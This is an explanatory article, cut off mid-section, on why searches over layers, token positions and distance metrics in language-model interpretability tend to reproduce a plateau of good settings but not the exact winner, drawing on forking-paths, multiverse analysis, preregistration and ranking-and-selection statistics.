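# Why interpretability searches replicate a family of settings but not the exact winner

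## What an interpretability search chooses, and what counts as replication

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In a large language model, that means studying the vast number of intermediate values the model computes for each prompt. Some of these values may indicate a property researchers care about, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model's answer is wrong. No theory predicts where in the network that property will be easiest to detect or which measure will detect it best, so researchers try many combinations of location and measure, score each one, and report the one with the highest score.

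When someone repeats such a search on new data, the best combination often differs from the original one but comes from the same part of the network. Whether that counts as a successful replication depends on what the first study claimed.

### Layers, token positions and activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta that appears in many interpretability papers, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

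Neither part overwrites the vector. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field, each part adds its output to what is already there:

vector after layer 18 = vector after layer 17 + attention output of layer 18 + MLP output of layer 18

This running total is the residual stream. The vector after layer 18 equals the token's starting vector plus everything the first 18 layers added. Only one layer's addition separates neighbouring layers, so they hold much of the same information.

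Each token has its own residual stream, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, and attention draws only on the current token and earlier ones. It therefore matters which token position, or place in the sequence, a researcher reads from. Researchers often choose the last token of the prompt because its vector can hold information from the whole prompt. An activation is any internal value that the model computes on a given input, but here it usually means the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position.

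For a long time, researchers usually took features from the final layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks and found that intermediate layers often gave better features than the last one. Results like this are why researchers now search over layers.

### Probes, distances, patching and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen model's activations to predict a property. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026), which uses probes to detect false answers, describes the standard linear version. It takes the activation at one chosen layer and position, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, sums the results and converts the total into a probability. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the property, but it doesn't show that the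 model uses that information, and the probe may have learned another property that correlates with the target.

The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof that this area equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful requests get scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones get 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

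Some studies skip the classifier and measure the distance between two activations, which requires choosing one of several distance metrics. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) searches over two metrics as well as the layer. Cosine distance, 1 − (u·v)/(|u||v|), depends only on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), measures how far a vector x lies from an average μ after allowing for how the vector's components vary and correlate. It needs an estimate of the covariance matrix Σ, which can be unreliable when the vectors have many dimensions and there are few examples.

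Activation patching is an experiment on the running model. A researcher gives the model "The capital of France is", replaces one activation with the corresponding activation from a run on "The capital of Italy is", and measures how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) treats the change in output as the component's indirect effect, a term from causal statistics. Patching can therefore support a causal claim, while a probe supports only a correlational one. It still involves a search, because the researcher must choose which layer and position to patch and what to put there.

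A circuit is a set of model components, together with the connections between them, that jointly produce some behaviour, so a search for a circuit returns a subset of the network instead of a single location. The best-known example involves two attention heads (a head is one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer). One head attends to the previous token. The other, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

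### A toy search with 640 settings

Suppose a team wants to use a 32-layer model's activations to tell whether the model has answered a factual question wrongly. The team considers all 32 layers and four token positions: the last token of the question, the last token of the prompt, the first token of the answer and the last token of the answer. The first two positions differ because chat models add formatting tokens after the user's text. The team also considers five distance metrics: cosine, Mahalanobis, Euclidean (straight-line distance), Manhattan (the sum of the absolute differences) and correlation (cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean).

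A *setting* is one full combination of layer, token position and distance measure, such as layer 18, last prompt token and cosine distance. For each setting, the team computes the average activation on questions the model answered correctly. It then measures how far the activation for each new question lies from that average, and treats a larger distance as a sign of a wrong answer. The setting's score is the AUROC of that distance. With 32 layers, 4 token positions and 5 distance measures, the team gets 640 scores and reports the highest.

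The *search grid* is all the settings a study tried or could defensibly have tried, so here it contains at least 640 settings. A sixth reasonable metric would bring the total to 768, even if the team never ran it. The *winner* is the setting that scores highest on the data used for the search.

A *family* is a set of related settings defined by a rule. For example, the middle third of the layers, at the last prompt token and under cosine distance, is a family of 11 settings, from layer 11 to layer 21. A *plateau* is a run of settings whose true scores are nearly equal and higher than the rest. A setting's true score is the score it would get on unlimited data from the same source. The researcher chooses the family, but the plateau depends only on the true scores, so the two may not coincide. If the toy model's plateau runs from layer 16 to layer 22, the middle-third family misses one layer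 of the plateau and includes five layers outside it.

Real searches produce such plateaus. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a probe at every layer of a model to detect faulty reasoning. The AUROC formed a broad plateau in the upper-middle layers, with its peak at layer 23. Reporting only layer 23 would correctly identify the best layer but omit that other layers in the plateau performed almost as well.

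### Seeds, splits, datasets and models

"We repeated the analysis" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in how hard they test a result.

The mildest repetition changes only the *random seed*, the number that fixes a program's random choices. If the training and test examples stay the same, a new seed changes things like a probe's starting weights and the order of the training data. This tests whether the fitting procedure is stable. For some probes it tests nothing, because a regularised logistic regression, for example, has one best solution that a properly run fit will reach from any start. A seed can also control which data is used. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses the seed to draw the training examples, so its three seeds give three training samples, all scored on one fixed test set.

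A *new split* divides the same dataset differently into training and test portions. It shows how much the result depends on which examples are in each portion. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that, in deep learning, new starting weights changed scores much less than new splits did. Error bars based on seeds alone are therefore likely to be too narrow. A new split can't show how much the result depends on the dataset's quirks, because every split has them.

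A *new dataset* removes that protection. It may come from the same kind of source, or differ in wording, subject or the sort of error it contains. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on two question sets and tested them on a third, rotating through trivia, school mathematics and medical examination questions. The linear probe's AUROC on the unseen set was between 0.51 and 0.57, close to guessing. This test is severe because the probe's learned weights had to carry over as well as its layer and position. A researcher can also keep the layer and position but train a new probe on the new data, which tests only whether they are still a good choice.

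Researchers can also repeat a search on a *new model*, which may be closely or distantly related to the original. The closest kind has the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine such versions of each of four small Pythia models, looking for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerged at about the same point in training, around step 1,000, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports much the same for heads that help a model resolve ambiguous words. Changing the seed for the starting weights produces a different model, so it is a far stronger test than reseeding a probe.

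Re-running someone's code on the original data is none of these. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which proposes checking interpretability research by executing it, scores separately whether a fresh attempt reproduces the reported results and whether the findings extend to a new model, new data or a related task. A search can pass the first check perfectly and still fail the second.

### From layer numbers to relative depth

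Layer numbers can't be compared directly between models with different numbers of layers. Layer 18 is 56% of the way through a 32-layer model but only 23% of the way through an 80-layer one. Researchers therefore compare relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

Converting layer numbers to fractions of depth can reveal a regularity across models. Wu and Wei trained truth probes on every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, which have between 24 and 80 layers. The best layer ranged from 16 to 64, but always lay between 64% and 80% of depth. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared three models at matched depths. Averaged over three tasks, their best layers were 14, 18 and 24, but the choice of layer mattered little from three-eighths of the depth upward, where AUROC varied by no more than 0.04 between layers for any one model and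 task.

Relative depth is still a convention, and it assumes that each stage of processing takes up the same share of the layers in a deeper model. Mrykhin and Malykh have evidence against this from three Qwen3 models. For probes that predict a false answer before the model has written it, the median best layer was at 68%, 69% and 83% of depth, but a steadier 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end. Attention heads can't be matched by position in either way because, as Trott points out, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 5 in one model has no counterpart in another.

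### Does the score hold up, and does the same setting win?

Repeating a search can test two things, which papers often conflate. One is whether the winning setting scores about as well on new data. The other is whether the same setting wins again when someone reruns the whole search from scratch.

Learning theory has a formal definition of replicating an exact result. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) starts from this definition, under which an algorithm is replicable if, for most random seeds, running it on fresh samples from the same population gives the same result. Outputs that differ don't count as a replication, even if they all score well. The paper calls this definition powerful but highly restrictive, and proposes weaker versions, one of which requires only that the outputs agree on most inputs.

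In the toy grid the two questions can easily get different answers. Suppose the team runs its search twice, each time on 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from the same source. With samples of that size, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.012. These are invented scores for some of the layers at the last prompt token under cosine distance, with every other setting in the grid scoring lower than the winner both times:

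| Layer | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 17 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 18 | **0.87** | 0.85 |
| 19 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 21 | 0.85 | **0.87** |
| 22 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 28 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Layer 18 wins the first search with a score of 0.87 and scores 0.85 on the second sample, where layer 21 wins. The small drop is ordinary selection optimism, the amount by which a winner's score on the search data exceeds its expected score on new data. Layer 18 is still usable as a detector, but the change of winner removes the evidence that the model represents its errors *at layer 18*, as opposed to layer 17 or 21. The average over layers 16 to 22 is 0.85 in both samples.

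The winning setting can also replicate without its performance replicating. On a new dataset, layer 18 might again have the highest AUROC, but at only 0.56, which would make it nearly useless as a detector.

*BLADE* (2026) gives a real example of the first pattern. Its method cuts a model's reasoning short once the model has worked out enough to answer, and it uses an automatic search to choose a small set of layers to monitor. The researchers ran the search ten times on each of two Qwen3 models, keeping the data split fixed. The chosen layers overlapped little between runs, and the layer rankings were almost uncorrelated, yet the AUROC barely changed. Rerunning the search on the same split is the mildest kind of repetition, and it was enough to change the winner. The paper accordingly describes its search as finding an effective compact representation, and does not claim to have found a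 unique set of critical layers.

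## How analysis choices multiply before and during a search

The 640 settings in the toy search cover only the choices the team made openly. Before scoring anything, the team also had to decide which questions to keep, how to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and what to do about extreme activation values. Each of these is a *fork*, a point in an analysis where several choices are defensible and the data may influence which one the researcher picks. Most evidence about the effects of forks comes from psychology and brain imaging, where researchers have studied them since the early 2010s.

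### One analysis can still involve many comparisons

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so one planned test on noise gives a false positive 5% of the time. Twenty independent tests on noise give at least one false positive 64% of the time.

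If a researcher reports all twenty tests, anyone can correct for the number. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for twenty tests and about 0.00008 for the toy team's 640. The correction is too strict when the tests overlap, but it keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5% or below.

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) described a case this correction does not cover. They write T for the test statistic, y for the data and φ for all the choices behind the test, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. In a planned analysis, the researcher fixes φ in advance and computes T(y; φ). In an open search, or "fishing", the researcher computes T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best. In the garden of forking paths, the researcher computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but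 φ depends on the data, so different data would have led to a different test.

Suppose a team wants to know whether activations differ between right and wrong answers, and is considering two token positions. It plots both, sees a clearer gap at the last token of the prompt, and runs a test only there, at the 5% level. If there is no real difference and the noise at the two positions is independent, the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The rate would be the same if the team had run both tests and reported the more significant result, but because it ran only one, it sees no need to correct for multiple comparisons.

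Gelman and Loken's real examples include two 2013 papers on the menstrual cycle, both in *Psychological Science*. Beall and Tracy reported that women near peak fertility, which they defined as days 6 to 14, were more likely to wear red or pink. Durante and colleagues studied politics and religion, comparing women on days 7 to 14 with women on days 17 to 25 and excluding everyone else. Gelman and Loken argue that if the days Durante and colleagues excluded had spoiled Beall and Tracy's result, Beall and Tracy could have switched to the narrower comparison and correctly believed that they were following the literature.

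Beall and Tracy objected that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept that no one searched through comparisons for a significant result. But they argue that a p-value depends on data that could have occurred but did not, so anyone who relies on one has to consider how they would have analyzed those other data. A hypothesis such as "fertility affects clothing" is also too vague to determine a single test. They concede that multiplicity matters much less when effects are large and measurements are precise.

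### How far the choices can move a result

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called these choices researcher degrees of freedom. They simulated 15,000 experiments on pure noise, starting with 20 participants per group, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses reached p < 0.05.

| Freedom the researcher uses | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
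| Choose between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and choose which to report | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The two outcome measures had a correlation of 0.5, and the false-positive rate would have been higher if they had been less correlated. With a perfect correlation, the rate would have stayed at 5% because the measures would have been the same variable. Neighbouring layers also give correlated results, so choosing among them inflates the rate less than choosing among the same number of unrelated measures.

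Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show what the freedoms allow. They reported that 20 students were nearly a year and a half younger, by their own birth dates, after hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after a control song (p = 0.040). The fuller account includes 34 students, a third song, several unused questions and checks for significance after roughly every ten participants. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33. They rejected a Bonferroni-style correction for such choices because nobody can say how many of them contributed to a given finding.

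Researchers can instead run every defensible analysis and look at all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) called this a multiverse analysis and applied it to data from the Durante team's two studies. For the first study, they listed five ways to define fertile days, two ways to estimate the next period, three ways to classify relationship status, three rules for excluding women by cycle length and two for excluding them by certainty about dates. That makes 180 combinations, or 120 after removing the inconsistent ones. The published effect on religiosity had p = 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave p < 0.05. In the second study, the published effect had p = 0.004, and 88 of 210 combinations gave p < 0.05.

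The grid also showed that much of the variation in the second study came from one ambiguous answer option, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. Clearer wording would have cut the first study's 120 combinations to 40. Better measurement can therefore remove some choices before the analysis starts.

A multiverse analysis displays the spread of results but doesn't test it. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) added a test. The researcher lists every reasonable specification (the paper's word for one full set of analysis choices), plots the estimates in order of size, and tests whether the whole curve could have come from noise. For a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, 37 of 1,728 specifications were significant. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms 500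 times and reran all 1,728 specifications each time. At least 37 were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffles, so the joint p-value was 0.85. The same test supported a field experiment's finding that job applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls from employers, with 85 of 90 specifications significant and a joint p-value below 0.002.

In the hurricane result, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates pointed in the predicted direction, but the joint test on that count gave p = 0.156, because specifications that share the same data tend to agree even when there is no effect. For the same reason, a long run of neighbouring layers that all score above chance is weaker evidence than the number of layers suggests.

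### Seventy teams, one dataset

Multiverse and specification-curve analyses rely on someone's judgement of what other researchers might reasonably have done. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) observed what 70 teams actually did with the same brain scans, taken from 108 people performing a task about decisions under risk. Each of nine hypotheses predicted activity in a particular brain region in relation to some feature of the task. The teams had up to 100 days to analyse the data as they normally would and answer yes or no to each hypothesis, and no two teams used the same workflow.

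For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result, and for three others only 5.7% did. Teams were more divided on the remaining five, with between 21.4% and 37.1% reporting a significant result. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority (the maximum possible is 50%).

The teams also submitted the maps behind their answers, which show the strength of the effect at every point in the brain before any cut-off, and these agreed far better than the answers did. For each hypothesis, a large cluster of teams had similar maps, with average correlations between 0.44 and 0.85 inside the cluster. Teams with similar maps still gave opposite answers. In one cluster for the first hypothesis, 38% of teams said yes and the rest said no.

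Even when the organisers applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps, the teams' answers varied about as much as before, so differences in the final cut-off can't have been the main cause of the disagreement. Earlier processing mattered too, and the strongest predictor of a yes was how smooth a team's final map was. Two well-correlated maps can fall on opposite sides of the same threshold because a correlation compares their patterns and ignores how high their values are overall. When the organisers combined the maps statistically, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses.

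In a layer search, the curve of scores across layers corresponds to the map, and the winning layer corresponds to the yes-or-no answer. The toy team's two samples gave similar curves but different winners.

Some of the spread came from mistakes, though. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams' maps showed the opposite pattern to everyone else's, and four of those teams had used a model that failed to separate the effect of a gamble's potential gain from general activity during the task. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses maps from 55 of the teams, points out that multiverse analysis assumes every pipeline is correct. If faulty pipelines are left in, the spread will exaggerate how much legitimate choices matter.

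### The forks in an interpretability study

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their experimental methods differed. Lan and colleagues add that headline results often leave out the details needed to judge such experiments, and that interpretability has no widely enforced standards for checking them.

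In the toy study, the first choices concern the data. The model refuses some questions and answers others differently each time, so the team must decide which prompts to keep. It must also decide whether to label answers by matching them against a reference answer or by having a second model judge them. Both choices change the problem as well as the measurement. For example, dropping questions with inconsistent answers may raise the AUROC because the remaining questions really are easier, but the higher score will carry over only to data filtered the same way.

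The team then chooses how to read the activations. After picking a *token position*, it can use that token's vector alone or average it with its neighbours' vectors, which is called *pooling*. A few components of the residual stream often have far larger values than the rest and can dominate a straight-line distance, so researchers sometimes *clip* them, replacing any value beyond a set limit with the limit itself. The team makes these choices before it picks the *layer* and the *metric*, which are the choices most people have in mind when they talk about a search. Metrics also matter in patching experiments, where Lan and colleagues warn that measuring the output in logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) instead of probabilities can reverse the ranking of important components.

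The last choices concern scoring. Researchers who train a *probe* must choose its type and how strongly to regularise it. The toy team trains no classifier, but it can score each answer by its distance from the average right answer, or by that distance minus the distance from the average wrong answer. A *threshold* turns scores into verdicts, and a *seed* may determine which examples go into the averages.

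There seems to be no published count of how often interpretability papers declare each fork, so the last column below is a judgement about common practice.

| Fork | The toy team's options | Number | What papers usually declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts kept | All; no refusals; no refusals or inconsistent answers | 3 | The final number, seldom the result with the dropped prompts included |
| Labels | Matching; a second model as judge | 2 | The method, seldom the result under another |
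| Token position | The four positions of the original search | 4 | The position in the main result, not always the others tried |
| Pooling | One token; its average with the four before it | 2 | A line in the methods, or nothing outside the code |
| Clipping | None; at 3 or at 5 standard deviations | 3 | Often nothing outside the code |
| Layer | All 32 | 32 | Usually a score for every layer |
| Metric | The five distances | 5 | The metric in the main result, sometimes others in an appendix |
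| Probe | The two scoring rules | 2 | The type, less often the fitting details |
| Threshold | None needed, since AUROC covers them all | 1 | The value, seldom the reason for it |
| Seed | Any number | not counted | How many seeds, less often what they control |

Multiplying these choices gives 46,080 settings, not counting seeds, which could increase the total without limit. A paper that reports the whole 640-setting search shows one setting in 72. A paper that plots only the layer curve, at the best position and under the best metric, shows 32 settings, or one in 1,440. A Bonferroni correction for the 640 settings would also be too small if the team chose among the 72 combinations of the other choices after looking at the results.

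This matters even if the team didn't try all 46,080. Perhaps its first curve across layers was jagged, someone noticed the refusals and removed them, and the curve became smooth. Removing refusals is reasonable, and the team did it only once. But if the first curve had been smooth, nobody would have looked for refusals, and they would still be in the data. Published code helps a reader see the analysis the team chose, but usually not the ones it abandoned or would have chosen with other data. Huntington-Klein et al. (2021) note that economics papers have room to describe only some of their researchers' choices, and that reviewers may be unable to judge the rest even with full replication code.

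If all 46,080 settings in the grid were pure noise and independent of each other, the highest AUROC would average about 0.58 with 500 right and 500 wrong answers, and nearly 0.75 with 50 of each. Real settings overlap heavily, which lowers both figures. Chance alone therefore can't explain the toy team's 0.87, so the size of the search doesn't undermine its claim that the activations carry information about errors. It could undermine a similar claim from a small sample. The team's claim that layer 18 beats layer 20 is not secure either, because it rests on a gap of 0.01 that a different clipping rule could easily reverse.

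### What preregistration can and cannot fix

Preregistration means recording the full analysis plan, with a date, before seeing the data. The analysis choices then don't depend on the data (φ rather than φ(y) in Gelman and Loken's notation), so the p-value regains its usual meaning. For a layer search, the plan would include the prompt filter, the labelling rule, every setting in the grid and the rule for picking the winner. A reader could then count the comparisons and correct for them.

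Gelman and Loken doubt that preregistration would suit most of their own work, because their most important hypotheses came from looking at data. They also think it means little for public data that researchers already know well. This second problem applies to interpretability too, because many teams study the same open models on the same benchmarks. A team that registers a prediction about the middle layers of Llama-3-8B has probably read papers that scored those layers. But interpretability teams can often write fresh prompts and run the model again, which makes it practical to follow Gelman and Loken's advice for fields where data is easy to collect. They recommend exploring freely first, then running a preregistered replication on new data. They cite a study of political attitudes by Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large, significant effect and repeated the experiment under a fixed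 plan before publishing. The replication had an estimated 99% chance of detecting the effect, but its result was not significant (p = 0.59).

Even a team with a preregistered plan may have to make new choices after seeing the data. If the model unexpectedly refuses a fifth of the prompts, for example, the team can at best report results with and without those prompts. Preregistration also doesn't reduce selection optimism. A team that registers 640 settings and reports the highest score will overstate that setting's performance as much as a team that searched the same 640 without a plan.

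Writing a choice down in advance doesn't make it less arbitrary either. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. Steegen et al. make the same objection to preregistering a single analysis, since it doesn't show whether the result would hold under other reasonable choices. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) write in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that preregistration limits p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant) but doesn't guarantee that the chosen specification is representative. If the toy team registers layer 18, the last prompt token and cosine distance, it gets a fair test of that setting but learns nothing about layer 17, or about layer 18 with the refusals left in.

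Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole specification curve instead. The toy team would commit in advance to running every setting it considers reasonable and to a summary of the results, such as the median AUROC. It would still have to defend its list, and other researchers might choose different settings. But Simonsohn and colleagues argue that selective reporting is harder to hide in a family of analyses than in individual combinations.

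## Why the exact winner changes while the region stays

A team could fix every analysis choice in advance, run the same search twice on fresh data, and still get two different winners. How often this happens depends mainly on how many settings have nearly the same true score.

### The chance that two searches agree

Let pⱼ be the probability that setting j wins a search on a fresh sample. If two searches are independent, setting j wins both with probability pⱼ × pⱼ. Adding this up over all settings gives the chance that the two searches have the same winner:

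P(same winner) = Σ pⱼ²

Now take a region R, which can be any set of settings chosen beforehand. The winner of one search falls in R with probability P_R, the sum of pⱼ over the settings in R. The chance that both winners fall in R is:

P(both winners in R) = P_R²

Dividing the same total probability among more settings lowers the first figure and leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose two searches each score every layer of a 32-layer model. A region of eight layers has a true AUROC of 0.85, and the other 24 layers have 0.75. Each measured score has a standard error of 0.01, and the errors are independent across layers and searches. The difference between two measured scores then has a standard error of √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014, so the gap of 0.10 is about seven standard errors. The chance that any of the 24 weaker layers wins a search is below one in ten billion, so both winners almost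 always come from the eight-layer region. Each layer in that region is equally likely to win, so the same layer wins both searches with probability 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8.

Real layers seldom tie exactly, so the table also covers a case in which one of the eight has a true AUROC of 0.852.

| True scores | Standard error | Best layer wins a search | Same winner twice | Both winners in the eight-layer region |
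|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers tied at 0.85 | 0.01 | 12.5% each | 12.5% | Almost 100% |
| One at 0.852, seven at 0.85 | 0.01 | 16% | 13% | Almost 100% |
| One at 0.852, seven at 0.85 | 0.001 | 71% | 52% | Almost 100% |
| All 32 layers tied | Any | 3% each | 3% | 6% |

Cutting the standard error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about a hundred times as much data, and even then two searches agree on the winner only about half the time. If the tie is exact, more data doesn't help. If all 32 layers were equally good, as in the last row, both winners would fall in a given block of eight only (8/32)² = 6% of the time, so agreement on the region isn't automatic.

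Both formulas assume independent searches. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, so agreement between folds overstates how often the same setting would win on fresh data. If the second search uses a different dataset, on which setting j wins with probability qⱼ, the chance of the same winner is Σ pⱼqⱼ and the chance that both winners fall in the region is P_R × Q_R. The region can therefore also fail to replicate if the plateau moves between datasets.

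### How many examples it takes to separate two layers

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a sample-size rule for comparing two language models on the same prompts. It works equally well for two layers of one model:

n = (z_a + z_b)² s² / D²

Here D is the true gap between the two layers' scores, and s² is the variance across examples of the difference between one layer's score and the other's. The value of z_a depends on the significance level, and z_b depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of size D. At 5% significance z_a is 1.96, and at 80% power z_b is 0.84, so (z_a + z_b)² is about 7.85.

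If the score is accuracy, the difference between two layers on each example is 1, 0 or −1. If exactly one layer is right on a fraction d of the examples, the variance of these differences is s² = d − D², where D is their mean.

If two neighbouring layers disagree on 5% of examples and differ in accuracy by 0.002, s² is almost exactly 0.05, and n = 7.85 × 0.05 / 0.002², or about 98,000 examples. If two distant layers disagree on 20% of examples and differ in accuracy by 0.10, s² is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and n is about 150.

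Near-tied layers are hard to separate because their disagreements almost cancel out, which is why the first case needs so many examples. Among 98,000 examples, the neighbouring layers disagree on about 4,900. The better layer is right on roughly 2,550 of those and the worse one on 2,350, a lead of about 200 compared with a chance variation of about 70. With 1,000 examples, the size of the toy team's sample, the expected split is 26 to 24, and the worse layer comes out ahead in more than a third of samples. If every disagreement favoured the same layer, the gap would be 0.05, and about 150 examples would be enough at the same 5% rate of disagreement.

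A search would need more than 98,000 test examples, because the rule covers one pair of layers chosen in advance and a winner has to beat all 31 others. A Bonferroni correction for 31 comparisons raises the figure to about 200,000. The rule also leaves out the variation in a probe's weights from one training sample to another, which a larger test set can't remove.

The examples must also be independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analysed a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Interpretability datasets that fill a few sentence templates with different names probably have the same problem.

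AUROC isn't an average over single examples, so a team using it would have to estimate the variance of the difference another way, such as by repeatedly resampling the data. The required sample size still grows with the inverse square of the gap.

Large public benchmarks have the same limit. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the MMLU-Pro top ten were too small to resolve at 5% significance and 80% power, even with 12,032 questions.

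### What correlated errors change

The worked example assumed independent errors, but a search normally scores every layer on the same examples. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy questions, all the layers' scores rise together. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two correlated scores:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If two settings' scores each have a standard error of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is 0.0045, compared with 0.014 if the scores were uncorrelated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that perfect correlation can reduce the variance of the difference to zero.

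The figure of 98,000 examples already includes this benefit. For two layers with accuracies near 85%, disagreement on 5% of examples implies a correlation of about 0.8. A team that treated the scores as independent would calculate that it needed about 500,000 examples.

If all eight tied layers have equally correlated errors, the shared error shifts their scores together without changing which one wins, so the chance that a replication picks the same winner stays at 1/8. Correlation does help a layer with a real lead, such as the one at 0.852. At a correlation of 0.99, only a hundredth of the error variance is left to separate the layers, which helps that layer as much as a hundred times the data would. In practice, the layers with the most highly correlated errors are usually close neighbours, whose true scores are also likely to be close.

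The correlation between layers' errors usually fades with distance, which can make layers at the edge of a plateau win more often than equally good layers in the middle. Suppose each layer's error equals the previous layer's error plus a new, independent random step. On a plateau of eight exactly tied layers, the first and last layers each win 21% of searches, while the two middle layers each win 8.5%. Two searches pick the same layer 14% of the time, slightly more often than they would if the layers' errors were independent.

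### Ranking and selection

Statisticians were working on this problem by the 1950s, trying to pick the best grain variety or drug treatment from noisy trials. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) traces how the field developed from there. The field's basic measure is the probability of correct selection, the chance that a procedure picks the option with the highest true mean.

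Without further assumptions, no fixed amount of data can guarantee a high probability of picking the best setting. Suppose a procedure picked the better of layers A and B at least 95% of the time, however close their true scores were. It would pick A at least 95% of the time when A was slightly better, and at most 5% of the time when B was slightly better. But the chance of picking A normally changes smoothly with the true scores, so it can't jump from 5% to 95% as A goes from slightly worse to slightly better.

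In 1954 Robert Bechhofer proposed a way around this. The researcher chooses a value δ, the smallest difference worth detecting, and the guarantee applies only when the best option leads by at least that much. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) defines the *indifference zone* as the cases where the best option leads the second best by less than δ. The eight tied layers are in this zone for any δ, so Bechhofer's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

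Researchers can instead aim for a *good selection*, meaning any option within δ of the best. With δ at 0.01, any of the eight layers qualifies, and picking the layer with the highest score succeeds almost every time. Hong and colleagues warn, citing counterexamples, that a procedure with Bechhofer's guarantee doesn't necessarily guarantee a good selection.

The main alternative to Bechhofer's method, as Milton and Rizvi explain, is subset selection, which Shanti Gupta introduced in 1956. It returns a set of options that contains the best one with a stated probability. The method in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (Adrian, Soloff and Willett, 2024) also returns a set, but guarantees that the set is stable rather than that it contains the best option. This method repeats the selection on many random subsamples and gives each candidate a weight, which for a simple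 search is the share of subsamples it won. In a layer search, these weights estimate the pⱼ. The method then returns every candidate that could have had a clear lead if the weights had been slightly different.

For example, the rule returns the second and third candidates when the weights are 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, but only the third when they are 1/9, 1/9 and 7/9. Keeping the top three every time would be unstable when eight layers tie, and would keep two unnecessary layers when one clearly wins. The guarantee limits how often removing one data point produces a set that shares no candidate with the original.

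### Finding a good setting costs less than finding the best

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, or arms. A player with many of them wants to find the one that pays best in as few pulls as possible.

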